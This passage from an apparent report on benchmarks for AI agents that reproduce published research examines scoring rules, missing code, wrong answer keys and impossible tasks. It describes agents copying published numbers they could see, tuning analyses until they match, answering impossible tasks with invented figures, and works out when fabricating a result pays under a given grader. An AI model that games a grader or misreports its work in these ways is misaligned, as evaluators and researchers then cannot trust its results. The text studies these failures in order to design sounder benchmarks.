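Once five functions were missing, most models almost never passed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but the pattern is still informative.

Kim and colleagues describe the drop from one function to two as precipitous. Most of it follows from the scoring rule, which requires the agent to get both functions right. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 36.5% chance with each function, its chance with two is 0.365 × 0.365, or 13.3%. The observed rates are all somewhat lower than this calculation predicts, so a second gap may make the first harder to fill. But with at most 100 tasks per setting, this extra difficulty is uncertain. The decline would be much smaller if graders gave credit for each correct function.

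The amount of missing code also changes which skill the benchmark tests. With one function removed, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with access to the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could usually infer the function from the surrounding code. With four functions removed, it never passed without the paper. Removing only a little code therefore mostly tests whether an agent can read code, so designers have to remove a lot to test whether it can turn a published description into a program.

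### Social science papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues withhold the paper and all of its code from the agent. A language model first extracts a description of the methods and a blank copy of each results table. The agent gets these and the data, and writes Python programs to fill in the tables. It can't copy the results because it never sees them. In early versions of the system, agents could see the results and often copied them.

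The 48 papers contain 222 usable tables, with 5,149 regression coefficients (estimates of how strongly one quantity is associated with another). The researchers scored agreement in several ways, the loosest being whether a coefficient has the right sign. A stricter test is whether it falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, passed this test with over 80% of the coefficients it produced. As with the black hole masses, the interval is a generous standard for an agent that has the same data as the authors.

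Finally, each number gets a letter grade based on its percentage difference from the published value.

| Grade | Difference from the published value |
|---|---|
| A | Less than 2% |
| B | 2% to 20% |
| C | 20% to 40% |
| D | 40% to 60% |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign |
| F | No number |

Published values very close to zero have absolute limits instead of percentage tolerances, which work poorly near zero. The researchers grade a table by converting each A to 5 points, each B to 4 and so on, and averaging the points. The best agents got an A on more than a fifth of the tables and at least a B on more than 60%.

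The main results leave out every F, so if an agent fills in two cells of a ten-cell table correctly and leaves eight blank, the table gets an A. If the blanks counted as zero, the table would average 1 point, an E. This choice affects the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

| Agent | Right sign, among coefficients produced | Right sign, with missing coefficients counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
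| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 85.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 84.9% | 74.8% |
| GLM-5 in SWE-agent | 80.1% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 79.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in SWE-agent | 78.0% | 58.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 moves from fourth place to first when blanks count as wrong. Neither scoring method is quite fair. Ignoring blanks lets an agent skip difficult cells, while counting them as wrong penalizes it for cells that nobody could fill in, since some of the papers came with only part of their data.

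Kohler and colleagues also try a compromise, in which a blank counts against an agent only if at least one other agent produced a number for that cell. This is an easy way to estimate which cells could be reproduced, but it accepts any number as proof. If one agent guesses a value for an impossible cell, every agent that correctly left it blank is penalized.

### Who caused the failures

To find out why tables scored badly, Kohler and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's code with the original code, list the differences and trace each one to its source. It found between 374 and 494 differences per agent. The largest group arose because the papers omitted or misdescribed something the original code did. Agents' own errors were the second largest group, though a fairly small one for the strongest agents. Missing data and mistakes in extracting the methods caused most of the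 rest. The researchers conclude that poor documentation may now limit reproduction more than the agents' abilities do.

This is plausible, but the division of blame is not very reliable. In one political science paper, the authors used a specialised analysis to estimate how much of an effect works through an intermediate cause. Several agents replaced it with simple differences between averages. The language model blamed Claude Code for contradicting the methods description, but blamed the paper for omitting the procedure when OpenCode made a very similar substitution. Both agents had worked from the same description, so it's hard to see how both verdicts can be right.

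In a 2019 study cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, Edward Raff made a sustained effort to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). Even a very good agent shouldn't be expected to score 100% on papers like these, and part of any shortfall may be due to the papers.

### Accepting more than one method

When a paper leaves out a detail, two careful agents can make different assumptions and get different grades. Kohler and colleagues give three examples.

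| Missing detail | Claude Code assumed | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 assumed, correctly | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number that marks Democrats in the data | 100 | 200 | C and B |
| The answer codes that indicate support for Democrats | A1 and A2 | A4 and A5 | D and B |
| The type of F-statistic in the table | A software package's default | The Kleibergen–Paap version | D and B |

The first two details are facts about the data, so each has only one right answer, and an agent that gets it wrong has confused Democrats with another group. To make grading fair, the benchmark's designers should supply the missing code unless an agent could work it out from the data. Both versions of the F-statistic are legitimate, so a grader could accept either one, as long as the agent says which it used.

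Kohler and colleagues tell agents to make reasonable assumptions where the description is incomplete and to record them in comments. But the grade depends only on the numbers, so a well-documented assumption gets no credit if it differs from the original authors' choice.

The chance of picking the original analysis by luck falls quickly as a paper omits more choices. If a paper omits three choices with two reasonable options each, eight different analyses fit its description, and an agent that chooses at random has a one in eight chance of running the original. This may help explain why agents are so inconsistent on these papers. When the researchers repeated the reproductions of 20 of them, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs by the same agent.

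Accepting any of the eight results would be too lenient if they vary widely, because a wrong analysis could easily land near one of them. It is better to run all eight analyses beforehand and store each result with the choices that produced it. The agent declares its choices, and the grader compares the agent's result with the stored result for those choices. A pass then means that the agent correctly carried out a reasonable interpretation of the paper. This is a weaker claim than that it recovered the published value, so the benchmark should report the two separately.

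Designers need to finalize the list before any agent starts. Alizadeh and colleagues show that a subtle change in the instructions can push agents to search for an analysis that matches the published results. When a paper is underspecified, such an agent has many options to try and can describe whichever one produces a match as a reasonable assumption.

### The same agents with the authors' code

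Alizadeh and colleagues test the opposite situation, in which agents get both the data and the authors' code. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Kohler and colleagues also tested two of the agents, so those agents' results can be compared across the two studies.

| Agent | With code: tasks answered correctly | Without code: coefficients within 2% |
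|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 93.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 62.1% | 32% |

The columns come from different papers and use different standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much having the code helps. The second column also leaves out coefficients that the agent never produced. But a drop from 93% to 34% is large enough to suggest that having the code matters a great deal.

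The gap between the two agents also nearly disappears without the code. Many of Codex's failures in the first column had little to do with statistics. It gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, often because a software package was missing or the authors' code contained a file path from their own computer. Claude Code fixed such problems every time, and an agent that writes its own program never encounters them. Averaging scores from tests with and without code would therefore hide two different skills, since the first kind of test largely measures how well an agent repairs software and the second measures how well it works out what the authors did.

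### When an agent reports that the task is impossible

RECLAIM gives no credit for reporting that a target can't be computed, even when that is the best possible answer. An agent can state in its final report that it could not run the experiment and list what blocked it, but the judge scores only the work it did. Salunkhe and colleagues had already removed papers with missing materials, so an agent that reports a missing dataset has probably failed to find it. The judge notes when the agent may be right so that the researchers can recheck the paper. In an earlier version of the grading, an agent blocked by missing materials could get a 3 out of 10.

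The rule makes sense for a benchmark whose materials someone has checked, because agents give up too early. In ReplicationBench, they often called feasible tasks impossible. But datasets can go offline after the check, as happened with CORE-Bench, and outside benchmarks the materials may never have been checked. In those cases, the rule rewards a fallback answer more than an honest report that materials are missing.

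On RECLAIM's scale, an agent that tries, gets stuck early and admits it would score about 2. An invented result scores at least 8 if the judge believes it and 0 if the judge catches it. An agent would therefore raise its average score by inventing a result whenever the chance of the judge believing it is above 25% (0.25 × 8 = 2). If only full reproductions count, any chance above zero is enough.

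The social science tables have the same weakness. About 68% of the published coefficients are positive, so an agent that wrote a positive number in every cell without opening the data would get about that share of the signs right. If missing coefficients count as wrong, it would beat four of the seven real agents and roughly tie with another.

Alizadeh and colleagues take the opposite approach and include ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are unavailable. The correct answer is to say so, and both Claude Code and Codex did this every time when they had only the data and code. When the researchers repeated the test with the published paper included, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code (11 wrong answers over three runs of the ten tasks) and 90.0% for Codex (3 wrong answers). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

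The overall score doesn't show this. When Claude Code was given the paper, its accuracy on all 221 tasks rose from 93.4% to 94.5%. Its accuracy on the 211 possible tasks must have risen from about 93% to 96%, which more than made up for the false answers on the other ten.

### Paying for an honest answer

An example shows what different scoring rules reward. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them depend on data that nobody can obtain. An honest agent completes 40 of the other 80, correctly reports the 20 as impossible, and admits that it failed the remaining 40. A guessing agent completes the same 40 but submits fallback answers for the other 60, six of which match the published number. A quitting agent attempts nothing and reports all 100 tasks as impossible.

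| Scoring rule | Honest agent | Guessing agent | Quitting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for matching the published number | 40 | 46 | 0 |
| Also one point for any report that a task is impossible | 60 | 46 | 100 |
| One point for such a report only if it is true, and none for a number on an impossible task | 60 | 44 | 20 |

The first rule favours guessing and the second favours quitting. Only the third ranks the honest agent highest, and it requires someone to verify each "cannot be determined" verdict.

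Even the third rule has two flaws. A false report of impossibility costs nothing, so an agent that is stuck might as well make one. The remedy is to deduct f points for a false report. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that the task is impossible, reporting it gains q and loses (1 − q) × f on average, which is worthwhile only when

q > f / (1 + f).

If the deduction is one point, the agent should report a task as impossible only when it is more than 50% sure. With a deduction of a quarter of a point, the threshold is 20%, and the quitting agent's score falls from 20 to zero.

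The other flaw is that guessing still pays on the 40 tasks that were possible but too hard. Deducting points for every wrong number would be unfair to agents that ran a faithful experiment and landed outside the tolerance. The deduction should apply only when the grader finds that no computation produced the number. If a fallback answer matches with probability g and the grader detects it with probability d, guessing stops paying when the deduction is larger than

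g × (1 − d) / d.

If a blind guess matches 10% of the time and the grader catches half of all guesses, a deduction of 0.1 points is enough to cancel the expected gain from guessing. A copied value always matches, so the same grader would have to deduct a full point. A grader that caught 90% of copies would need to deduct only 0.11 points. Provenance checks therefore matter more than harsh penalties, especially when the agent can see the published result.

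Failing to find a file doesn't prove that it's unavailable. Salunkhe and colleagues had two language model agents independently search the web for a way around each apparent obstacle in the Reimplement tier. They treated a paper as blocked only if both searches failed, and kept two papers because one agent found a way around the obstacle. A grader could check an agent's report of a missing file in the same way. The agent should name the file, list where it looked and explain why the target depends on the file, so the grader can check these claims.

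It would be easier to create impossible tasks deliberately. A designer can take a task that agents are known to solve, remove a file it needs and block access to the web, much as AutoExperiment removes functions. The right verdict is then certain, and running the agent on the original task shows whether it also reports problems that don't exist. This would also provide many more examples than the ten that Alizadeh and colleagues used. With only ten, an agent that gets a quarter of such tasks wrong would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score (0.75¹⁰).

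## When the published result may itself be wrong

An agent with all the data and code it needs can do the analysis correctly and still get a number that differs from the published one, because the paper is wrong. A grader that compares results with the paper will then fail the correct analysis and pass one that repeats the error.

One ICML 2026 paper advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. If a benchmark had set 0.77% as the target result, an agent that counted the trained parameters in the released model would have failed, and one that copied the paper's figure would have passed. The paper could still be right if the authors uploaded the wrong model, but a grader couldn't tell from the number whether they had.

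Wrong targets also limit how well an honest agent can score. If 5% of a benchmark's targets are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly gets 95%, while one that copies every published value gets 100%. This matters little when agents reproduce only a fifth of the papers, as in RECLAIM. On a benchmark that agents have nearly solved, wrong targets could account for most of the remaining failures.

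### How often papers disagree with their own materials

Economics journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, which contains the data and code behind an article. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model work through 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals. Most earlier checks covered dozens or hundreds of articles. The workflow reruns the original calculations and compares the output with the published findings. For 3,460 of the packages (78%), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices.

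The 78% of articles that were flagged don't necessarily have wrong conclusions, because a single mismatch is enough for a flag and an economics article with its appendix can report hundreds of numbers. If each number had an independent 1% chance of disagreeing with the code's output, an article with 150 numbers would have a 78% chance of at least one discrepancy (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). A benchmark that took one number from each article would then have a wrong target only 1% of the time.

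Some flags may also be the workflow's own mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check that the workflow has read the original code correctly. They are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and they have finished less of the computing for appendices than for the articles themselves.

A narrower check produced a very different result. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that targets up to three estimates in each of 92 political science studies. It succeeded on 87% of them, and incomplete replication materials caused the failures. The two projects cover different fields and count success differently, but the number of values checked per article probably explains a good part of the gap.

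The seriousness of an error matters as much as its frequency. 程 also describes a GPT-5 system that searched published machine learning papers for objective errors and flagged at least one in 99.2% of them. Only 30.8% of papers from the NeurIPS machine learning conference and 23.8% from ICLR, a similar conference, had an error that might affect how a reader interprets the results. More than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas, so many would never appear in a benchmark's target number.

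An agent can miss the published result by a wide margin because it treats one unusual observation differently than the original authors did, even if both analyses are reasonable. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles for sensitivity to small changes in the data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

In machine learning, the more common problem is that the paper and the code describe different experiments. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 empirical papers at random and had an agent compare each paper's claims with its code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the described method and the implemented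 one. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

So these flags are mostly sound, but a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. The published number may be what the code correctly produces but not what the method described in the text would produce. In that case, an agent that runs the code will match the number, and one that follows the text will miss it.

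### RECLAIM's 76 misses

A wrong published result may also explain some of the 76 RECLAIM runs that carried out a faithful experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Without a human reproduction on the same machines, Salunkhe and colleagues can't distinguish an error in the paper from an agent's mistake or chance.

The uncertainty is large compared with the agents' scores. If none of the 76 misses was the agent's fault, the overall success rate would rise from 18% to 37%. The true figure is probably well below that, since some agents will have made mistakes that the judge didn't notice.

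An expert could narrow it down by repeating an experiment several times on the same machines.

| The expert's runs | The agent's result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the published value | Far from it | The agent made a mistake |
| Spread widely around the published value | Outside the tolerance but within the spread | Chance, with a tolerance that is too narrow |
| Close together but far from the published value | Close to the expert's | The paper is wrong, or the hardware or software changes the result |
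| Close together but far from the published value | Close to the published value | The agent copied the number or adjusted its analysis to match |

Even in the third case, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the original software and hardware before concluding that the paper is wrong. In the last case, a grader that assumes the paper is correct would record a full reproduction.

Salunkhe and colleagues decided against reproducing all the papers by hand because of the effort and because they would have had to confirm the intended procedure with every paper's authors. It would take less work to start with the papers on which several agents ran faithful experiments and missed the published result by similar amounts in the same direction. Chance rarely produces that pattern, so those papers would be worth an expert's time.

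### Reference runs before a task enters the benchmark

Some designers check that published results can be reproduced before testing agents on them. Kohler and colleagues used only papers whose results people had already reproduced, and PRBench's physicists reproduced each paper themselves. CORE-Bench takes its targets from the code's output, so a misprint in the paper can't cause an agent to fail.

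Using the code's output as the answer key works well when the agent's job is to run that code. If the agent has to write its own program, a bug in the original code carries over into the answer key, and an agent that implements the method correctly will get a different number. For that kind of task, the reference run should come from an independent program.

The reference run also has to start from the same point as the agent. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 human teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal.

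| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partially reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

About half of the articles that passed from the final dataset did not fully pass from the raw data. Some of these failures may be due to missing raw data or cleaning code, so the lower pass rate doesn't measure errors. But verifying a result from the final dataset doesn't show that an agent can reach it from the raw data. A designer who gives agents the raw data therefore needs a reference run that also starts from it.

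Reference runs can be expensive. The company SAI used agents to audit all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. A designer could afford reference runs for many more papers by choosing the cheapest experiment that supports each claim, as RECLAIM does.

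A benchmark that keeps only verified results also can't test whether agents notice wrong ones. Assuming that every paper is correct will never mislead an agent on such a benchmark, but it could lead to serious errors elsewhere.

### Asking the authors

The original authors can often settle a discrepancy fastest. They know which version of the code produced a table, and they may recognise that the agent's number comes from a setting they forgot to mention. If they confirm that a number is wrong, that is strong evidence, because they have an interest in defending their published result.

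The authors' denial is weaker evidence for the same reason. They may also have left research or lost the files, or they may not reply. A designer can't treat silence as agreement with either side, so a disputed target should stay out of the score until someone reruns the experiment.

Published papers aren't always corrected after an error is confirmed. Donoho (2025), in *Position*, argues that machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting papers and should create a track for refutations and critiques. Without corrections, a later benchmark can take the same wrong number from the same paper. Benchmark designers could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the targets they rejected and why.

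### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. According to Abid in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks during the 19-day event. These logbooks are public records of an agent's experiments, and they covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

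| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 |

An LLM judge graded each logbook claim by claim. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required participants to label small-scale experiments as "toy" rather than present them as full reproductions. A falsified claim earned as many points as a verified one, which removed the usual reward for matching the paper. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) also offered a $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result.

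According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Abid reports that reviewers disproved several of these claims but confirmed other errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function in one paper's theory and the one its code optimised. In another paper, padding tokens (filler added to make texts equally long) had distorted the evaluation. Authors confirmed several findings and began making corrections.

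With about 16 claims per paper, marking a random 1% of claims as false by mistake would leave about 15% of papers with at least one wrongly marked claim. The 23% is therefore not the share of papers with a confirmed error.

Many falsifications also directly contradicted results in other logbooks. According to a comment on a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, the judge marked 405 claims verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that another participant's agent had verified.

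In one case, a mathematical claim covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 model widths and found that the claim failed. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that the claim held. That agent also got a result at 0.66 that didn't match the claim, but attributed it to slow convergence.

The judge could reasonably accept both logbooks because it graded each on its own evidence. But a benchmark needs a verdict on the paper, and reaching one requires comparing the two experiments. Here the test at the endpoint is more informative, because a single failure within the stated range refutes the claim.

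### When agents agree with each other but not with the paper

When several attempts reach the same number and it differs from the published one, that seems to be good evidence of an error in the paper. The evidence is weaker if flawed attempts often go wrong in the same way.

Suppose the published number is wrong in a share e of tasks, and each of two attempts is equally likely to be sound or flawed, independently of the other. Two sound attempts always agree. Two flawed attempts land on the same wrong number, different from the published one, with probability c. The attempts can then agree against the paper in two ways:

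- both are sound and the paper is wrong, with probability 0.25 × e
- both are flawed in the same way, with probability 0.25 × c

The share of these agreements in which the agents are right is

e / (e + c).

If 5% of published numbers are wrong, the results are as follows.

| Chance that two flawed attempts share the same wrong number | Share of agreements in which the agents are right |
|---|---|
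| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% |

Nobody has measured c for reproductions, but shared mistakes do happen. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong AUC in two scaffolds. Changing the model helps only partly, since several agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues replaced a specialised analysis in a political science paper with very similar comparisons of averages.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) urges similar caution about AI-assisted economic theory. Two runs with different instructions, and without access to each other's output, derived the same central formula. But both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the paper warns against counting them as two fully independent results.

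Even very different models will agree on a wrong answer if the same thing misleads them. If a paper misdescribes its method, every careful reader will get the same number, and it will differ from the published one. Their agreement then comes from an error in the description, and the published number may be correct for the analysis the authors ran. An agent could check whether the error is in the description or the number by reading the original code.

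Agents that take the same shortcut can also all miss that a claim is false. In the ICML challenge, some counterexamples appeared only in long experiments, so agents that ran short ones missed them. If three agents had tested the disputed claim only at easy values of α, a majority vote would have confirmed it.

Graders should therefore reduce what the attempts have in common. One agent can work from the paper alone and another, using a different company's model, from the code. Neither should see the published number or the other's result. If the agents still agree with each other, a person should look for the step where their analysis departs from the paper's. A specific cause, such as a reversed condition in the original code, is much stronger evidence than another matching number, and other people can check it.

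### Studies known not to replicate

A benchmark can also include studies whose claims have already failed an independent test, so that an agent can't do well by always agreeing with the paper. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) does this with 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences. Agents have to recognise when a result doesn't hold (Center for Open Science, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, 2026).

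The benchmark tests replication as the National Academies define it, using new data. Human teams had already tried to replicate each study under SCORE, a US defence research programme. Each team preregistered its plan by recording the analysis and the standard for success before starting. The standard was typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The claims met it in 20 of the 39 studies.

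The agent goes through the same stages as the human teams. It extracts the claim and methods from the paper, searches the web for suitable new data, writes its own preregistration, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim met the standard. If the search fails, the agent can still continue, because Nguyen and colleagues supply the data for the later stages. An LLM judge compares the agent's work with the human team's documents at 3,128 checkpoints.

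Of the 19 studies in the published results, Nguyen and colleagues list 4 as meeting the standard and 15 as not meeting it. The models are old, but their scores still show that an agent can run an analysis well and reach the wrong verdict.

| Agent's model | Running the analysis (out of 100) | Interpreting the results (out of 100) | Correct verdicts, out of 19 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
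| GPT-5 | 96 | 93 | 15 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 76 | 13 | 66% |
| o3 | 96 | 88 | 11 | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68 | 55 | 7 | 44% |

o3 ran the analyses as well as GPT-5 did, but its balanced accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. An agent that answered "not met" every time would match GPT-5's 15 correct verdicts, but with a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

GPT-5's precision and recall imply that all four of its wrong verdicts were on claims that had failed to replicate. It either accepted those claims or reached no conclusion, which also counts as wrong. This is weak evidence because there were only 19 studies, but a benchmark of only reproducible papers can't detect the mistake of accepting a failed claim.

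When Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5 without the human-written code, its verdicts agreed less often with those of the human teams. Finding new data was much harder for the models than analysing it, and each model found every required source in at most 3 of the 19 studies.

A failed replication doesn't show that the original authors made an error. They may have computed their number correctly from an unusual sample, or the new study may have missed a real effect by chance. ReplicatorBench therefore tests whether an agent can conclude that a finding failed to replicate, not whether it can spot a wrong number in a paper. REPRO-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing for wrong numbers. It gives agents the original data and code for 112 social science papers that human graders had rated on a four-level scale from irreproducible to fully reproducible.

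Designers could also create wrong answer keys on purpose. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and code and made 543 synthetic ones for *SCICOQA*, which tests whether language models detect them. A designer could do the same with results by taking a task that agents reliably solve, changing the published value in the agent's copy of the paper, and leaving the data and code alone. The correct response is to submit the original value and report that it disagrees with the paper. An agent that submits the altered value has either copied it or adjusted the analysis until it matched.
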